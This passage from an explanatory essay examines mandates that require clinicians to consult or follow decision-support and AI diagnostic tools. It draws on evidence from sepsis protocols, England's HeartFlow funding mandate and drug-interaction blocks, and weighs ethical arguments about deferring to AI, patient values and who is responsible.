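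New York's result is the best for any of these mandates, and it concerns deaths rather than orders or prescriptions. But New York started with higher mortality, so it had more room to improve. Hospitals that look harder for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the protocols from that of public reporting, so hospitals might have improved mainly because the state was monitoring them.

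The rule also differs from a mandate to follow a diagnostic tool because it required hospitals to treat a known emergency quickly, in ways that most experts already supported. It is evidence that compulsion can work when the right action is fairly clear, but the right action is usually less clear to a GP deciding whether a sore calf contains a clot.

### Heart scans in England

England instead placed the requirement on the bodies that pay for care, which had to fund certain technologies from April 2021 under the health service's MedTech Funding Mandate. One was HeartFlow, which uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate how far narrowed arteries reduce blood flow. Doctors could use this estimate to decide whether a patient needed an invasive angiogram, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the arteries. The mandate made HeartFlow available but did not require any doctor to consult it.

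Fairbairn and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes and the health system*, studied 90,553 patients at 27 hospitals, of whom 7,863 had the flow analysis. Deaths were about as common when the analysis was available as when it was not. After adjustment, patients were about 7% less likely to have an invasive angiogram when it was available, and they had fewer other heart tests. The hospitals introduced the tool at different times and did not assign patients at random, so other changes in care could explain part of these differences.

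A funding mandate avoids several problems with the American rule. It adds no compulsory step to each order and gives doctors no reason to enter false details. But doctors who distrust the tool can choose not to use it, including those whose patients would benefit most.

### How the mandates compare

| Rule | What clinicians had to do | Main result | Ways around it | Patients' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
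| Medicare demonstration | Consult | Little change in the number of scans | Entering whatever got a good rating, or referring the patient | Focus groups with 13 patients, none aware of the software |
| Medicare scan law | Consult | Never fully enforced | Untested | No measurement found |
| Prescription databases | Consult | Fewer signs of misuse, but more heroin deaths in one study | Claiming an exemption | Individual reports of refused care |
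| Block on two drugs | Follow, or certify an exception | Far fewer joint prescriptions, four delayed treatments | Certifying the need for both drugs | Not measured |
| New York sepsis rule | Follow the hospital's protocol | Lower mortality than expected | Diagnosing milder cases | Not measured |
| English funding mandate | Nothing, but the health service had to pay | Fewer angiograms, no clear change in deaths | None needed | Not measured |

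The rules that changed practice most dealt with a narrow and serious danger. The rule on scans changed little, and it covered hundreds of situations, often ones where the guideline was weak or missing. Six rules are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the researchers measured different things, but it would make sense to start with the cases where experts agree most.

Workload is also poorly documented. Apart from the Medicare demonstration, where doctors estimated their own ordering times, these results don't show how much time a rule took or what clinicians stopped doing to make room for it.

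The most serious gap in the evidence about patients is on trust. Nobody tested whether compulsory use protected doctors' reputations where it was mandated. The nearest recent evidence is a survey of 1,007 Americans aged 65 and over, reported in RBMA's *New Survey* (2026). It found that 87% thought a physician's order for a scan should stand rather than be overruled by an insurer, and 84% wanted only a trained doctor to review their images. RBMA represents the managers of radiology businesses, which gain when insurers refuse fewer scans, and the survey didn't ask about software that advises a doctor. The results suggest that patients would object to a tool that could block their doctor's decision, but they are weak evidence about a tool the doctor only has to read.

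### The argument for following the better tool

If a tool is more accurate than a doctor, it may seem wrong for her to ignore it. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch develop this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021).

1. Clinicians ought to base their decisions on the most reliable source of knowledge available. A GP who disagrees with a heart specialist about a heart scan should normally accept the specialist's reading.
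2. For some tasks, AI systems are or will become more reliable than clinicians.
3. A source doesn't lose its authority because it is a machine or because the clinician can't follow its workings.
4. Clinicians therefore ought to bring their judgements into line with such a system, unless a stronger duty outweighs this one.

Bjerring and Busch use the argument to raise a problem, not to call for a mandate. They argue that a doctor who follows a system she can't understand can't explain to her patient why it recommends what it does, so the patient has less information when he decides what to do.

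The first three steps are somewhat persuasive. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool was right and the clinician wrong about 105, and the reverse was true of 55. If all she knows is that one of them is right about this patient and the other wrong, the odds are about 1.9 to 1 in favour of the tool, so it would be a mistake to go with her own opinion just because it is hers.

But a clinician usually knows more than that. Suppose the patient had a clear scan that morning, which the tool did not take into account, and that facts like this turn up four times as often when the tool is wrong as when it is right. The odds are now about 2 to 1 that the clinician is right. The argument therefore supports a duty to take the tool seriously and to override it only for a reason that concerns this patient, but not a duty to follow it whatever else the clinician knows.

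Defenders of the duty can reply that clinicians find such reasons too easily, and cite the sound warnings that clinicians in the Kenyan trial failed to act on. This is a good reply to a doctor who relies on a hunch, but it is less convincing when the doctor can point to a scan.

### When the tool is wrong locally

Step 2 is about accuracy in general, but a doctor needs to know whether the tool is accurate in her own clinic. At the second hospital in the earlier example, the tool was wrong in 130 of its 210 disagreements with the clinician.

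Guidelines have the same difficulty. One organisation in the Medicare demonstration estimated that 20–30% of the national guidelines in the software conflicted with its own standards of care. Some of those local standards may have been bad habits, which national guidelines are partly meant to correct. But leaders in the demonstration pointed out that many of the guidelines rested on expert opinion, and that the medical societies that wrote them had an interest in recommending scans.

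Testing the tool locally before making it compulsory, and again after each update, answers the objection for large hospitals but not for a small practice with too few patients to detect a fault. If all doctors have to follow the same software, a single fault also affects every patient it applies to until somebody finds it. Doctors who decide separately make different mistakes, and one may notice another's.

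### What the patient wants

A tool can be right about the disease and still recommend the wrong treatment for a particular patient. Rosalind McDougall (2019) made this case in *Computer knows best?* about IBM's Watson for Oncology. She argued that the system ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to survive, though some patients would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects. If doctors simply adopted the ranking, its emphasis on survival would replace the patient's own priorities, which McDougall saw as a new form of medical paternalism. She wanted developers to build systems that could take account of different patients' values.

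Patients' values matter in diagnosis as well as treatment. Suppose two men each have a 3% chance of a clot, leaving aside the blood test that NICE would recommend. The first thinks a missed clot would be 50 times as bad as a needless scan, so he should have the scan if his risk is above about 2% (1 in 51). The second thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so he should have the scan only if his risk is above about 5% (1 in 21). Even if the tool estimates both men's risk correctly, only the first should have the scan. A rule that sent everyone above a fixed threshold for a scan would therefore be wrong for one of them.

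Ezio Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that McDougall had confused giving advice with making decisions. A system that ranks treatments by survival gives useful information to the patient, who can still choose the second or third option with his doctor. This reply is strong if doctors only have to consult the tool, but it fails if they have to follow it, because the ranking then determines the treatment.

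Even if doctors can't explain an AI system's conclusion, they can tell patients how often a well-tested diagnostic tool is right. Alex London (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but could still tell patients that it was effective and what the risks were. A patient may nevertheless need to know why a tool reached its conclusion about him if he wants to dispute it.

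### Who answers for a compulsory decision

It seems unfair to blame a doctor for a decision she was not free to make. Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians’ Performance Be Assessed*, discusses an invented case that comes close to this. A trainee in intensive care accepted the hospital software's default ventilator settings. They were too high for his patient, who died. The trainee could have changed them but didn't know he needed to.

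Richardson argues that the hospital should compare the trainee with others who use the same software, and should not discipline him if most of them would have made the same mistake. In her view, the supervisors who failed to check the settings and the organisation that introduced the system should share responsibility. She also wants organisations to prove in practical trials that such tools work, since most American decision-support tools have never been tested that way.

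Comparing the trainee with his peers is fair to him but would not protect patients by itself. A bad default misleads all of them, so the worse the software is, the more normal each mistake will look. The standard works only if someone also holds the organisation to account. Where clinicians must follow the software, the employer would have to accept liability in advance for harm caused by following it, and existing law does not guarantee that it will.

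Doctors already obey many rules they did not choose, such as limits on who may prescribe certain drugs, and nobody thinks this destroys their responsibility. But those rules mostly forbid certain actions, whereas a mandate to follow a diagnosis requires a doctor to believe something about her patient, or at least to act as if she did.

### What each kind of mandate would need

A rule that requires clinicians to consult a tool should be based on evidence that they make better decisions with it than without it while they remain free to disagree. The tool should have an answer for most of the patients the rule covers, and the benefit should justify the time. The software in the Medicare demonstration met none of these conditions. The AI checker in the Kenyan clinics is a better candidate, since clinicians who had it made fewer errors, but their visits were longer and the benefit to patients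 remains uncertain.

Rule-makers might want to exempt doctors who already make good decisions. Congress asked about such an exemption, and Timbie and colleagues advised finding an effective system first. Identifying these doctors would also be hard, because most physicians in the demonstration placed fewer than 20 orders in two years, and the software could rate about a third of those orders. A doctor whose orders are appropriate 90% of the time has a better than even chance of at least one poor rating in seven rated orders.

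A mandate to follow a tool needs evidence that the tool is more accurate than the clinician, and also that it is right more often than she is in the cases where she has seen its advice and wants to override it. The argument for a duty to follow tends to leave out the second kind of evidence. In the example of 1,000 patients, the clinician rejected about 31 helpful corrections and 44 harmful ones. Forcing her to follow the tool would reverse all of these rejections, and her patients would lose about 12 correct diagnoses overall, even though the tool is more accurate than she is on her own.

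In the trial with difficult written cases, GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who had access to it. If that gap held for real patients, a mandate to follow the tool would prevent more mistakes than it caused. It might not hold, because researchers write such cases with all the relevant facts included, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to discover the facts, and the tool depends on what she enters. Doctors in the Medicare demonstration learned to enter whatever got them the scan they wanted. Clinicians who had to follow a tool they distrusted would have an even stronger reason to do this.

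Any strict rule also needs an exception that doctors can use quickly enough when a patient needs urgent care. A form lets doctors override a bad instruction, but filling it in may take too long, as it did in the Pennsylvania trial. Another option is to have the doctor talk to a colleague. Ip (2013) describes an American scheme in which doctors had to speak to a radiologist before completing an order of uncertain value. This takes two people's time, so it would suit a few expensive decisions better than everyday prescribing.

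Penn Medicine's hospitals chose a similar approach after the trial, and a pharmacist now calls when someone orders both warfarin and the antibiotic. Strom described the combination as one of the very few drug interactions that had been shown to matter, so it is about as strong a candidate for an absolute rule as medicine offers. Yet about 300 patients a year there still receive both drugs, and for some of them, such as certain people with HIV, that is the right treatment.
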